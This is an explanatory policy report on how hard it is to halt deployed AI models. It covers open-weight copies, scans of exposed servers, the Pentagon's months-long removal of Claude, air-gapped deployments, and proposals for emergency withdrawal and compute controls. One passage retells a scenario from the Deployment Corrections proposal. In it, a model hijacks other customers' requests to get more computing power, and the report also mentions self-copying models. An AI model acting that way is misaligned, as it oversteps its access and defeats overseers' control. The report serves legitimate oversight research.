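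Fine-tuned versions spread even faster. About a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted more than 500 derived versions. They had 2.5 million downloads in total, five times as many as the original. Perplexity, an AI search company, soon published a version it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors.

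Hugging Face could slow all this by removing the files, a sensible first step in any halt, but it would also have to find the duplicates. One user's account holds K3's weights in 96 files under the same description as the original, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. That description also links to ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models. Another repository, Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2.6*, is a full copy of an older Kimi model with a separate history, so it would survive if Moonshot deleted the original. Removing every public copy would prevent new downloads but would not stop copies already downloaded from running.

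Current licenses do little to help a developer halt an open-weight model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model with almost no conditions. Willison reports that Moonshot's license for K2 added only a requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name. A future license could give the developer the right to recall the model, and big hosts would probably comply, but the developer would have to sue the rest one at a time.

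### What governments restricted when they restricted DeepSeek

R1 made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, and governments began restricting it within days. Most were worried that DeepSeek's own service sent users' data to China.

| Authority | What it restricted |
|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek's handling of Italians' data; the app left Apple's and Google's Italian stores |
| Texas, January 2025 | The app on state government devices |
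| Australia, February 2025 | DeepSeek's products on federal government systems and devices |
| South Korea, February to April 2025 | New downloads of the app |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner, June 2025 | Asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app in Germany |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | DeepSeek's products in public administration |

The measures against the app only partly restricted public access. South Koreans who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website still worked. The bans on official devices were stricter, but they applied only to government staff, who could still use DeepSeek on their own phones.

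None of these measures stopped the model. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud the day before Italy's order, and Amazon followed a day later. In May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, although it was selling access to R1 on its own servers. These policies are consistent because a copy on Microsoft's machines doesn't send anything to DeepSeek. The Czech cybersecurity agency made the same distinction when it exempted open DeepSeek models that an office runs locally with no connection to DeepSeek's servers.

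The US defense policy law for 2026 went further by requiring the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek from its systems, regardless of who runs the model. But the law binds only the Pentagon and its contractors.

These restrictions are weak evidence about how a halt would go, because no government tried to carry one out. An American host running R1 solved the privacy regulators' problem. If R1 itself had been dangerous, the authorities would have needed to reach that host too, along with every private copy. Apple and Google could do most of what Italy or Germany wanted because they control most people's access to phone apps, but no two companies have similar control over access to the weights.

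### Searching the internet for private servers

Some private copies are easy to find because their owners have left them open to the internet. Ollama, a popular free program for running models at home or at work, by default accepts requests only from the computer it is on. Owners can change one setting to accept requests from other machines, and Ollama doesn't require a password. If no firewall protects the computer, anyone on the internet can then use the model.

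Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, looked for such servers in 2025 with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They searched for Ollama's usual network port and typical replies, then checked which servers had a model ready. They found about 1,100 servers, and roughly 20% would answer a stranger's request. About 37% were in the United States, 23% in China and 9% in Germany.

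In January 2026, the security company SentinelOne and Censys, which maps the internet, published a much larger search that found about 175,000 Ollama servers in 130 countries, around 30% of them in China. Nearly half of the servers could call outside tools, so a stranger might be able to use them to run code or contact other systems as well as produce text.

Most of the difference between 1,100 and 175,000 probably comes from the method. Talos took a quick look, whereas SentinelOne and Censys added up everything they saw over 293 days. They made 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. If they recorded each server about once a day, about 25,000 were visible on a typical day, which is close to the persistent core of 23,000 that they identified separately. That core is a better estimate than 175,000 of the number to contact in a halt, since many home computers change their internet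 address and might be counted several times in the total.

The scans miss servers that careful owners have put behind a firewall, and servers running other software, such as vLLM. The counts may also include decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Most of the servers in the larger scan ran models from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, many of which fit on one ordinary graphics card. A search for copies of K3 would find far fewer, because K3 needs two linked servers, which few people have at home.

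Model names can also mislead an inspector. In 2025, a person who asked Ollama for "deepseek-r1" normally got a model with eight billion weights, which DeepSeek had made by training a smaller model on R1's answers. The full R1 has 671 billion weights. Counting the servers that listed this name would greatly overstate how many were running the full model.

An authority that finds a server gets an internet address, and would then need the internet provider to identify the customer. Across 130 countries, that could take weeks even with good cooperation. Someone who wanted to keep a forbidden model could close the port to hide the server from the next scan.

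### The arithmetic of asking everyone to stop

Suppose an authority asks every host of a model to stop, and each independently complies with probability 0.99. The chance that all *n* hosts comply is then 0.99ⁿ, which falls quickly as *n* rises.

| Hosts | Chance that all comply | Average number that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 3, as for Opus 5 on the public clouds | 97% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 16, the named hosts of Kimi K3 | 85% | 0.16 |
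| 69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 300 | 5% | 3 |

For 300 hosts to have the same 95% chance of all complying as five hosts do, each could refuse only about one request in 5,800. No voluntary scheme is likely to be that reliable. Even with 99% compliance, an average of 230 owners of the 23,000 persistent servers in the larger scan would refuse.

The calculation assumes that hosts decide independently, but their decisions are correlated because they read the same news, hire similar lawyers and answer to a fairly small number of governments. Suppose that in 95 cases out of 100 the evidence of danger is clear and each host complies with probability 0.999, while in the other five the evidence is disputed and the probability drops to 0.82. A typical host still complies 99% of the time, but the chance that all 300 comply rises from 5% to about 70%, because most refusals fall in the disputed cases. In a disputed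 case, an average of 54 hosts would refuse.

Shared influences can also lower the odds of a complete halt. If Beijing told Chinese companies to ignore an American request, every host there might refuse at once, and the halt would fail however willing the others were. The odds depend heavily on whether the governments involved agree, which the simple formula leaves out.

The probability that a host agrees to stop also changes over time. Once most hosts have stopped, the remaining ones can sell to the customers of all the others. A company that would have agreed in the first hour may reconsider on the third day, when it is one of two hosts still selling the model.

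Counting every host equally is another weakness, because a few hosts handle much of the traffic. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* puts Fireworks alone at over 40 trillion tokens a day, about four times OpenRouter's total that August. If ten hosts served 90% of a model's traffic and 290 small ones split the rest equally, three small hosts that refused to stop would keep only 0.1% of the original traffic between them. They would attract new customers, but they couldn't serve many without more chips.

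As in the Heron example, whether it is acceptable for 0.1% of use to continue depends on the danger. If a model gives bad medical advice to millions of people, stopping 99.9% of its use solves nearly all of the problem. But if it can help someone make a biological weapon, one private copy may be enough. A model that could copy itself from server to server would not need any host's permission to spread. A complete halt therefore matters most for the rarest and worst dangers, but it is also the outcome that 300 hosts are least likely to achieve.

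### How far behind the best closed models they are

The closer open-weight models are to the frontier, the more such a halt matters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the overall leader, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and it has grown by a day each day since because no better open-weight model has appeared. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

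Other methods give somewhat longer gaps. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards estimate an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026, which is about equivalent to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

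| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026, as of June | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| LessWrong post, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests deserve extra weight because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public test, and its score will then overstate what it can do elsewhere. Closed developers can do this too, so it explains the difference only if open-weight developers do it more. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag behind the frontier longer.

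It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb put it at almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 at the end of 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Epoch AI, however, found that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Overall, the evidence seems to support a gap of three to ten months, with the lower end applying to skills that public tests measure well.

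In June 2026, the US government had Fable 5 withdrawn because officials feared what hostile users might do with it. By November 4, 145 days later, anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Keeping Fable 5 offline permanently would have delayed public access to that general level of ability by less than five months.

The officials were worried about skill at hacking, which is different from general ability. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before the release. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above K3's 33%. Anthropic could add a better classifier to Fable 5 after a jailbreak came to light, but a developer can't force an update on weights that other people hold, so Moonshot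 had good reason to act before the release. The owner of a copy can still fine-tune it on the removed material.

Open-weight models are already useful to attackers. An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* research describes how Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. If a criminal did the same through a developer's own service, the developer could close the account, but that wouldn't work against a criminal running a private copy.

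### The argument over recall

In *Open Language Models*, an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert (2026), who studies open models, asked both who should control the world's most dynamic technology and whether open platforms are controllable. People who disagree about open release often answer only one of these questions.

Critics of open release argue that a developer who publishes weights gives up the power to correct a mistake. A closed-weight developer that discovers a problem after release can still withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in an evening. After an open release, the developer can only stop its own service and ask others to do the same. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on how likely the danger is, only on whether anyone might later want to reverse the decision.

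Supporters of open-weight models reply that whoever has the power to recall a model may use it badly. They can point to the letter that took Fable 5 offline worldwide and to OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Mozilla gives smaller examples, such as a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose crop disease with a model that works on a phone with no signal. Nobody can withdraw these tools because of a dispute in Washington or an AI company's change of strategy.

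Both sides agree that no one can stop the model, but they disagree about whom to fear. Mozilla's examples are very convincing for small, specialized models. A model that recognizes diseased cassava leaves will never need an emergency halt. The examples are less convincing for K3.1 Pro, a 2.8-trillion-weight model that scores 81% on a hacking test and that few farmers or broadcasters could afford to run themselves. It mostly gives independence to companies and governments that can pay for servers. That independence still has some value, especially to countries without a frontier developer of their own.

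Open release is somewhat safer because open models lag behind the frontier. When K3.1 Pro's weights came out, people had already been using a closed model of similar ability for 64 days, and some dangers of that level of ability would have shown up by then. But the lag doesn't protect against flaws specific to K3.1 Pro, and it offers less protection as it shrinks.

Developers could add their own delay by selling access first and publishing the weights later. Moonshot waited twelve days, which is very little time to find problems that only heavy use reveals. A wait of three or six months would let the developer withdraw the model if something went wrong, and customers would get the weights in the end. The developer would risk a rival publishing a better model first. One country can't easily impose such a wait alone. Mozilla writes that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer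 of 2026. If it had banned American open-weight releases, Ergo might never have come out, but K3.1 Pro, which is about three months ahead of it, would still have been available to download.

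## Sovereign and classified deployments

A developer may also be unable to halt a closed-weight model that it has supplied to a government. Armed forces and intelligence agencies run models on classified networks that have no link to the internet, and some states pay for AI systems on their own territory so that no foreigner can switch them off.

The best-documented attempt to remove a model from such networks is the US government's phase-out of Claude, which President Trump ordered on February 27, 2026. The Pentagon was reportedly still using Claude seven months later.

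### The order to stop using Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had access, through Anthropic's partners, to Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those two as well, and it refused.

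In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* attributes the exception to the technology already being embedded in military platforms.

About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, which the law he used defines as a risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system. He also barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic, but said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. In a March 5 memo, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks. Bot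 Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates the memo to March 6 and adds that removal was to happen "as soon as practical", so 180 days was the maximum.

Civilian agencies had no such grace period, and several acted the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on the AI platform it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked its staff from using Claude. The Treasury announced on March 2 that it was ending all use, and Claude was gone from its systems by the end of that week. The Department of Homeland Security planned to block Claude with firewalls.

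These agencies cut off only their own staff, and the commercial service kept running for everyone else. Still, the dates are good evidence that an ordinary office can stop using a model within hours or days when its managers are willing to do without it.

### What was still running, and when

In early March, US forces in the Middle East were relying on Claude in Palantir's data platform, the Maven Smart System. The Next Web (2026) noted that the military was using the model in its operations in Iran even as Hegseth labeled Anthropic a risk. On March 17, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements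 on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the first figure for progress on September 10. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that he expected to finish by the end of September.

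The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of that report, says the department missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) adds that several of the BBC's sources said Claude remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran.

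| Date in 2026 | What happened | Where the Pentagon was still using Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump orders agencies to stop | Military systems generally |
| March 5 | Memo sets a limit of 180 days | Maven, including for operations in Iran |
| March 17 | Official says the switch is over a month from starting | The same operations |
| June 8 | Department is testing rival models | Classified systems |
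| September 10 | Michael says 90% has moved | About a tenth of classified work |
| October 5 | BBC reports that use has ended | Nowhere, by the department's account |

Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right if some of the last tenth supported the war in Iran through systems other than Maven. Michael also had a reason to make the move sound smooth. By either account, the department missed its own deadline, and the process took up to 220 days from Trump's order. Anthropic and Amazon had withdrawn Fable 5 from the public within five hours of receiving their order.

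The reported announcement covers only use of the models, so it does not show whether anyone erased the weights. It also may not cover every Anthropic model. According to news reports that the court cites, the Pentagon's National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's newer Claude model, Mythos, in April, apparently while the rest of the department was removing other Claude models.

### Switching off and replacing

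Stopping the software that serves a model takes about as long on a classified server as on any other. The Pentagon took months because it wanted a working substitute first. It had to choose new suppliers, test their models, approve them for secret material, connect them to software such as Maven and teach people to use them. A former defense official told the BBC that such tools don't simply plug in and out, and that removing one after integration is painful.

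Testing alone can be slow. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operations, its staff and cloud providers run security tests and compare the model's answers with those of people and earlier models. They would presumably do the same for a model from OpenAI or Google. Anthropic doesn't seem to have caused the delay, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

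Michael told reporters it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. The department now uses several. If it had approved a second model for Maven before the dispute, it could probably have switched in days or weeks, much as Notion moved its agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in one evening. A backup also helps with safety, because an officer who has one can turn off a model that starts to misbehave and keep working.

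The 220 days are poor evidence of how long an emergency halt would take, because the Pentagon had no complaint about Claude's behavior. The court noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If Claude had started inventing targets, commanders could have turned it off within the hour and gone back to slower methods.

But the case is some evidence of how willing the department would be to halt a model. Its leaders had formally declared that using Claude endangered national security, yet they kept using it in a war because losing it seemed worse. If a developer warned them of a danger that hadn't yet appeared on their own network, they would face a similar choice and might well wait.

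A government may try to prevent a developer from halting a model. When Hegseth met Amodei in February, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. The same threat could work against a developer that wanted to withdraw a model from the military for safety reasons.

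### The court rulings

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had designated it a risk under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the first designation on March 26. Her ruling let civilian agencies use Claude again. It didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers.

The second designation rested on a 2018 law about security in government purchasing, which sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 that court refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. According to MeriTalk, the two spring rulings together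 shut Anthropic out of defense contracts but let it continue working with other agencies.

Both courts then issued final decisions, and they disagreed. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on September 25 the appeals court upheld the second designation two to one, finding "ample support" for it. The dispute may continue. In October, Vincent described a brief in which 17 former officials from both parties asked the appeals court to reconsider and warned that its ruling will "threaten all defense contractors".

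The lawsuits had little effect on the removal, because a customer doesn't need a court's permission to stop using a product. The Pentagon kept moving its work to other models whether it was losing in San Francisco or winning in Washington.

### How a model runs on a disconnected network

On an ordinary cloud, the operator can reach every server over the network, but a disconnected or "air-gapped" system has no link to the outside. The developer hands over the model's weights, and the customer's staff or contractors check the files, carry them across the gap on approved storage devices and load them onto servers inside. Users send requests over the internal network, and their prompts, the model's answers and the records of what the model did all stay there.

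Lin's order is unusually clear about what Anthropic can do after it delivers a model, because the two sides argued about that. Anthropic's role ends once it has provided the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. It then cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or read the prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon tests and installs in place of the old.

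The Pentagon had first argued the opposite. In the memo behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. On March 17 he told the court it was reasonably likely that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off. He dropped the claim in his next statement, a week later, and the government eventually said that real-time access was not its "true concern". It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery.

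A regulator might want every developer to have a remote off switch for safety, but to a general it looks like a means of sabotage. Anthropic defended itself by showing that it had no such switch. Other developers that want military customers now have a strong reason not to build one.

The products that bring models onto these networks differ in who operates them. Google Distributed Cloud consists of servers and software that Google supplies for a customer's own building. Its air-gapped version works without a connection to Google or the internet, and the customer or a trusted contractor can run it. Google made its Gemini models generally available on it in August 2025. To halt Gemini there, Google would have to ask whoever runs the machines.

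Amazon's classified regions for the US government are also cut off from the public internet, but Amazon builds and runs them with security-cleared employees. Claude first became available on secret US networks in late 2024, through Amazon's cloud and Palantir. Amazon's staff could physically stop a model in one of these regions, but they would be very unlikely to do so without the government's agreement. The choice of operator therefore affects who carries out a halt more than who decides on it.

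### What the developer can still revoke

A developer keeps some influence over a disconnected copy, though most of it works slowly.

| What the developer does | Effect on a disconnected copy |
|---|---|
| Closes the customer's online account | None |
| Withholds new versions and fixes | The old version keeps running and becomes outdated |
| Ends the license by contract | Further use may be a breach, but the copy still runs |
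| Lets a built-in license expire | The copy stops at the next check, if the software enforces the date |
| Asks the operator to stop | The copy stops if the operator agrees |

A contract, unlike a built-in license, cannot by itself stop a customer from running a model. Anthropic's two restrictions on military use existed only in a contract, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. An expiry date in the same contract would not have stopped a customer determined to continue either. The developer could sue for damages, but a government might respond that the case involved state secrets.

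With a built-in license, the developer supplies a signed file with an end date, and the serving software will not run after that date unless the customer loads a new file. If each file lasts 90 days and the developer decides on a halt at a random moment, the copy runs for another 45 days on average and 90 at most. Files that last a week would cut the average to three and a half days, but someone would have to carry a new one into every sealed site every week.

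Few armed forces would accept built-in expiry, because a model could shut down during a battle if a courier was late, the outcome Michael's memo warned about. The customer also controls the machine and its clock, so a government with good engineers might defeat the expiry check. Built-in expiry is more promising for civilian customers, who can tolerate an interruption and are less likely to tamper with the software. It would at least ensure that a forgotten copy eventually stops.

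### Three national deployments

Governments outside the United States buy their own AI systems partly to protect themselves from US government decisions such as the June 2026 export-control order, which led Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 in one evening. Their arrangements vary a good deal, and so does the protection they provide.

| | France | United Arab Emirates | Singapore |
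|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Mistral's models for the armed forces | Stargate UAE, a data center in Abu Dhabi | Gemini for government agencies |
| Who controls the site | The French state | G42, an Emirati company | The Singaporean agencies |
| Who supplies the model | Mistral, a French company | OpenAI | Google |
| Law that governs a stop order at the site | French | Emirati | Singaporean |
| US influence over running copies | Very little | Strong, through the American operators | Little if the system is disconnected |

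France comes closest to full independence. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral that covers models running on French-controlled infrastructure. The French government has authority over the developer, the site and the user. The US government could restrict further sales of American chips, but it couldn't order anyone to turn off the chips already in France.

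Stargate UAE is outside the United States but depends heavily on American companies. Under the plan announced in May 2025, G42 builds a one-gigawatt cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The US government could order OpenAI and Oracle to stop a model, and the UAE could order G42 to cut the power. Because either government could halt the copies there alone, this site is easier to stop than a purely American one, at least when only one of the two governments is convinced of the danger.

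Singapore's arrangement is the closest to the Pentagon's. Several Singaporean agencies, including the one that develops technology for the police and other security services, were early customers for Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. On a disconnected system, a US order to Google would stop new versions from arriving, but the installed version would run until Singapore's officials turned it off.

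All three governments might well agree to stop a clearly dangerous model, but they would want to see the evidence first, and some of it might be secret. If the evidence came from an American intelligence agency, officials in Paris or Singapore might get only a summary and would have to decide how far to trust it.

### Which countries have the chips

The most direct work on where public AI computing is located is a 2024 paper by Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins, researchers at the University of Oxford. They surveyed the regions that the largest cloud companies advertise and checked which GPUs customers could rent in each. They called countries with chips powerful enough to be useful for developing models, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, the "Compute North". Countries with only older chips, which are more useful for running finished models, were the "Compute South", and countries with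 no such cloud computing were "Compute Deserts".

A larger Oxford count, covering nine cloud companies at the end of 2024, found 132 AI computing hubs in 32 countries. American companies ran 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

Chips that can train a model can also serve it, so an inspector looking for running copies has to check countries with training chips as well as those with only inference chips. Older chips are poorly suited to the largest models. Nvidia's V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 893-gigabyte file would take at least 28 of them, or four ordinary eight-chip servers. A country with only chips like these could run many smaller models, but serving a frontier model there would be awkward.

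The count is almost two years old, and it leaves out private clusters, neoclouds and most local providers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) fills a few of the gaps in Asia by listing American cloud regions in Singapore, South Korea and India, and open or announced ones in Malaysia and Indonesia. It also lists two South Korean companies, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud, which Washington couldn't simply order to stop. But a cloud region may not contain AI chips, and an announced one may not exist yet, so these entries can't be added to the Oxford total.

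Most data center capacity is concentrated in a few regions. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts roughly half of the world's capacity in the United States and a substantial share of the rest in China, though its figures include non-AI computing. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region together host over 90% of leading firms' projected AI capacity.

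According to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft until recently had no data centers on the continent outside South Africa, and African companies have usually relied on cloud regions in Europe or the United States. If providers halted a model in those regions, most African users would lose it without any action by their own governments and without any say in the decision.

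### How many governments a worldwide halt would involve

The answer depends on whether one counts the governments that can give orders to the operators or the countries where the machines stand.

| What has to stop | Governments involved |
|---|---|
| An American closed-weight model on American clouds | 1, through the companies |
| The same model, plus disconnected copies in five other states | 6 |
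| Any model at all 132 hubs in the Oxford count, through the companies | The US, China and a few in Europe |
| The same 132 hubs, through the countries where they stand | 32 |

One government may be enough to halt a model like Opus 5. Amazon can switch off a region in Frankfurt from the United States without any action by Germany. Together, the US and Chinese governments have jurisdiction over the companies that run 126 of the 132 hubs (95%). That is far fewer governments than the number of regions suggests, although getting these two to agree could be harder than getting thirty others to.

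The higher figure applies when the companies can't or won't act, or when a host country objects because its hospitals or banks depend on the model. Allowing for new regions since 2024, local providers and sovereign sites, a reasonable guess is that 35 to 50 countries now have enough suitable chips to matter. Small open-weight models have spread much further, and the scans for open Ollama servers found them in 130 countries.

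Each disconnected copy can add another government that must agree to a halt. If each government had an independent 95% chance of agreeing, all six in the second row would agree about 74% of the time, and all 32 in the last row only 19%. These figures are only illustrative, because governments influence each other. Supplying five states with sealed copies would add very little to a model's total use, but in this example it raises the chance of an incomplete halt from 5% with one government to 26% with six.

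## Plans and legal powers for halting models already in use

Researchers were planning for emergency withdrawals nearly three years before the US government forced one. *Deployment Corrections*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in September 2023, was an early attempt to work out what a developer should do when a deployed model turns out to be dangerous. It covers only models that the developer or a partner still controls access to, because its measures are "largely unenforceable" for open-source ones. Later plans involve controlling the world's AI chips, and legislators have begun to write emergency powers into law. Most of this work is better suited to halting training than to halting a model that is running in many places.

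### What a developer can prepare

The 2023 proposal sorts a developer's options into five kinds, which can be combined. The developer can block some users or serve only approved ones, limit how many requests the model answers, remove features such as fine-tuning, forbid risky uses, or shut the model down. In one scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and users build agents that can now work without a break. Some of the agents help destabilize a small country's government, while others hunt for trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and keeps that limit in place for months while it tracks down the people responsible.

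Milder measures fail in another scenario. One copy of a model is asked to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, it breaks into the system that carries other customers' requests and replaces some of them with its own, so a growing share of customers get answers unrelated to their questions. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers, but about 15% of the answers they receive are still unrelated because the model is still running. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team consults the company's emergency plan and orders a full shutdown.

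*Deployment Corrections* mainly recommends that developers prepare a plan for withdrawing a model already in use. The plan should list the evidence that would trigger each response and name who can order a shutdown when senior managers are unavailable. Staff should rehearse it. Customers who can't safely lose service need a backup, and contracts that promise a minimum uptime need an exception for emergencies, or the developer will feel pressure to bring a dangerous model back. Any partner that holds the model's weights should be required to follow the developer's decision to withdraw it.

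The proposal also borrows from other industries. Any worker on Toyota's production line could stop it by pulling a cord. Several drug companies paused Covid-19 trials when a participant fell ill, and AstraZeneca then needed approval from regulators in five countries to resume one of its trials. In both cases, stopping is easier than restarting. A model on several clouds is harder to stop than to restart, because every operator has to act to stop it and any one of them can start it again.

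*Deployment Corrections* predicts that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model. A developer that does so may lose revenue, reputation and customers, and customers may sue if the contract didn't allow for a withdrawal. Less careful rivals can keep selling their models. Withdrawal can also seem pointless when open models may soon be as capable. One suggested remedy is a mutual insurance fund, like those shipowners use, to cover part of the loss when a company has to withdraw a model.

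Events since then have confirmed much of this. In June 2026 customers fell back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the government allowed approved organizations to use Mythos 5 first, and Anthropic added a new classifier before restoring Fable 5. OpenAI's terms with Amazon for GPT-6.1 Sol contain the kind of safety exception the proposal recommended. Open-weight models also caught up, with K3.1 Pro passing Fable 5's general score within five months.

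The evidence that developers hesitate to withdraw a model for fear of losing sales is weaker. Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 when officials first asked, but it thought the risk was small, so lost sales may not have been the reason. OpenAI's quick decision to restore GPT-4o after withdrawing it is better evidence that unhappy customers can change a developer's mind, though no safety problem was at stake.

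The 2023 proposal fits dispersed serving less well because it assumes the developer will pull the model, and it discusses cloud companies mostly in an appendix. The appendix suggests that cloud companies keep a direct phone line to law enforcement and plan for incidents jointly with developers. Amazon needs an emergency plan for Claude on Bedrock as much as Anthropic does, because Anthropic can't log in there.

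### Plans to halt AI everywhere

A company's emergency plan can't halt a model if the company won't use the plan, or if the model is already on other people's servers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines what governments would need in order to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. The paper distinguishes the power to restrict training from the power to restrict inference, and notes that measures aimed only at training become less relevant once a dangerous model exists.

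*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips, their buyers and their makers, meant to prevent training runs above an agreed size. Most of its mechanisms come from earlier work at MIRI, so the two shouldn't count as independent support for them.

The table lists the measures from this literature that matter most for a halt. The answers about training and inference are based on how each measure works. Barnett and colleagues grade a measure's readiness as "high" when it faces no technological obstacle, though it may face enormous political ones.

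| Measure | Stops training? | Stops inference? | Needed beforehand | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring data centers or switching them off | Yes | Yes, at the sites covered | A list of sites and the authority to act there | High |
| Licenses built into chips | Yes | Yes | New firmware on every chip and a body that issues licenses | Within a year |
| Hardware caps on the computation behind a model | Yes | No | New or refitted chips | Several years |
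| Limits on how many chips can work together | Large runs | Hardly | Rules for cables and networks, with inspections | Under a year |
| Chips designed only for inference | Yes, on those chips | No | New chip designs | 1 to 4 years |
| Encrypted weights that need an approved key | No | Only on unapproved chips | New or adapted chips and a body that holds the keys | 1 to 5 years |
| Limits on open release | No | No, but there are fewer hosts | A law or an agreement among developers | High |
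| Closing advanced chip factories | Slows future runs | No | Agreement among governments | High |

Several of these measures would do nothing about a dangerous model that is already in use. Limits on linking chips would obstruct a large training run, but a served copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only eight chips. Even for training, the limits may not stay effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind result in which developers trained a model with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between groups of chips.

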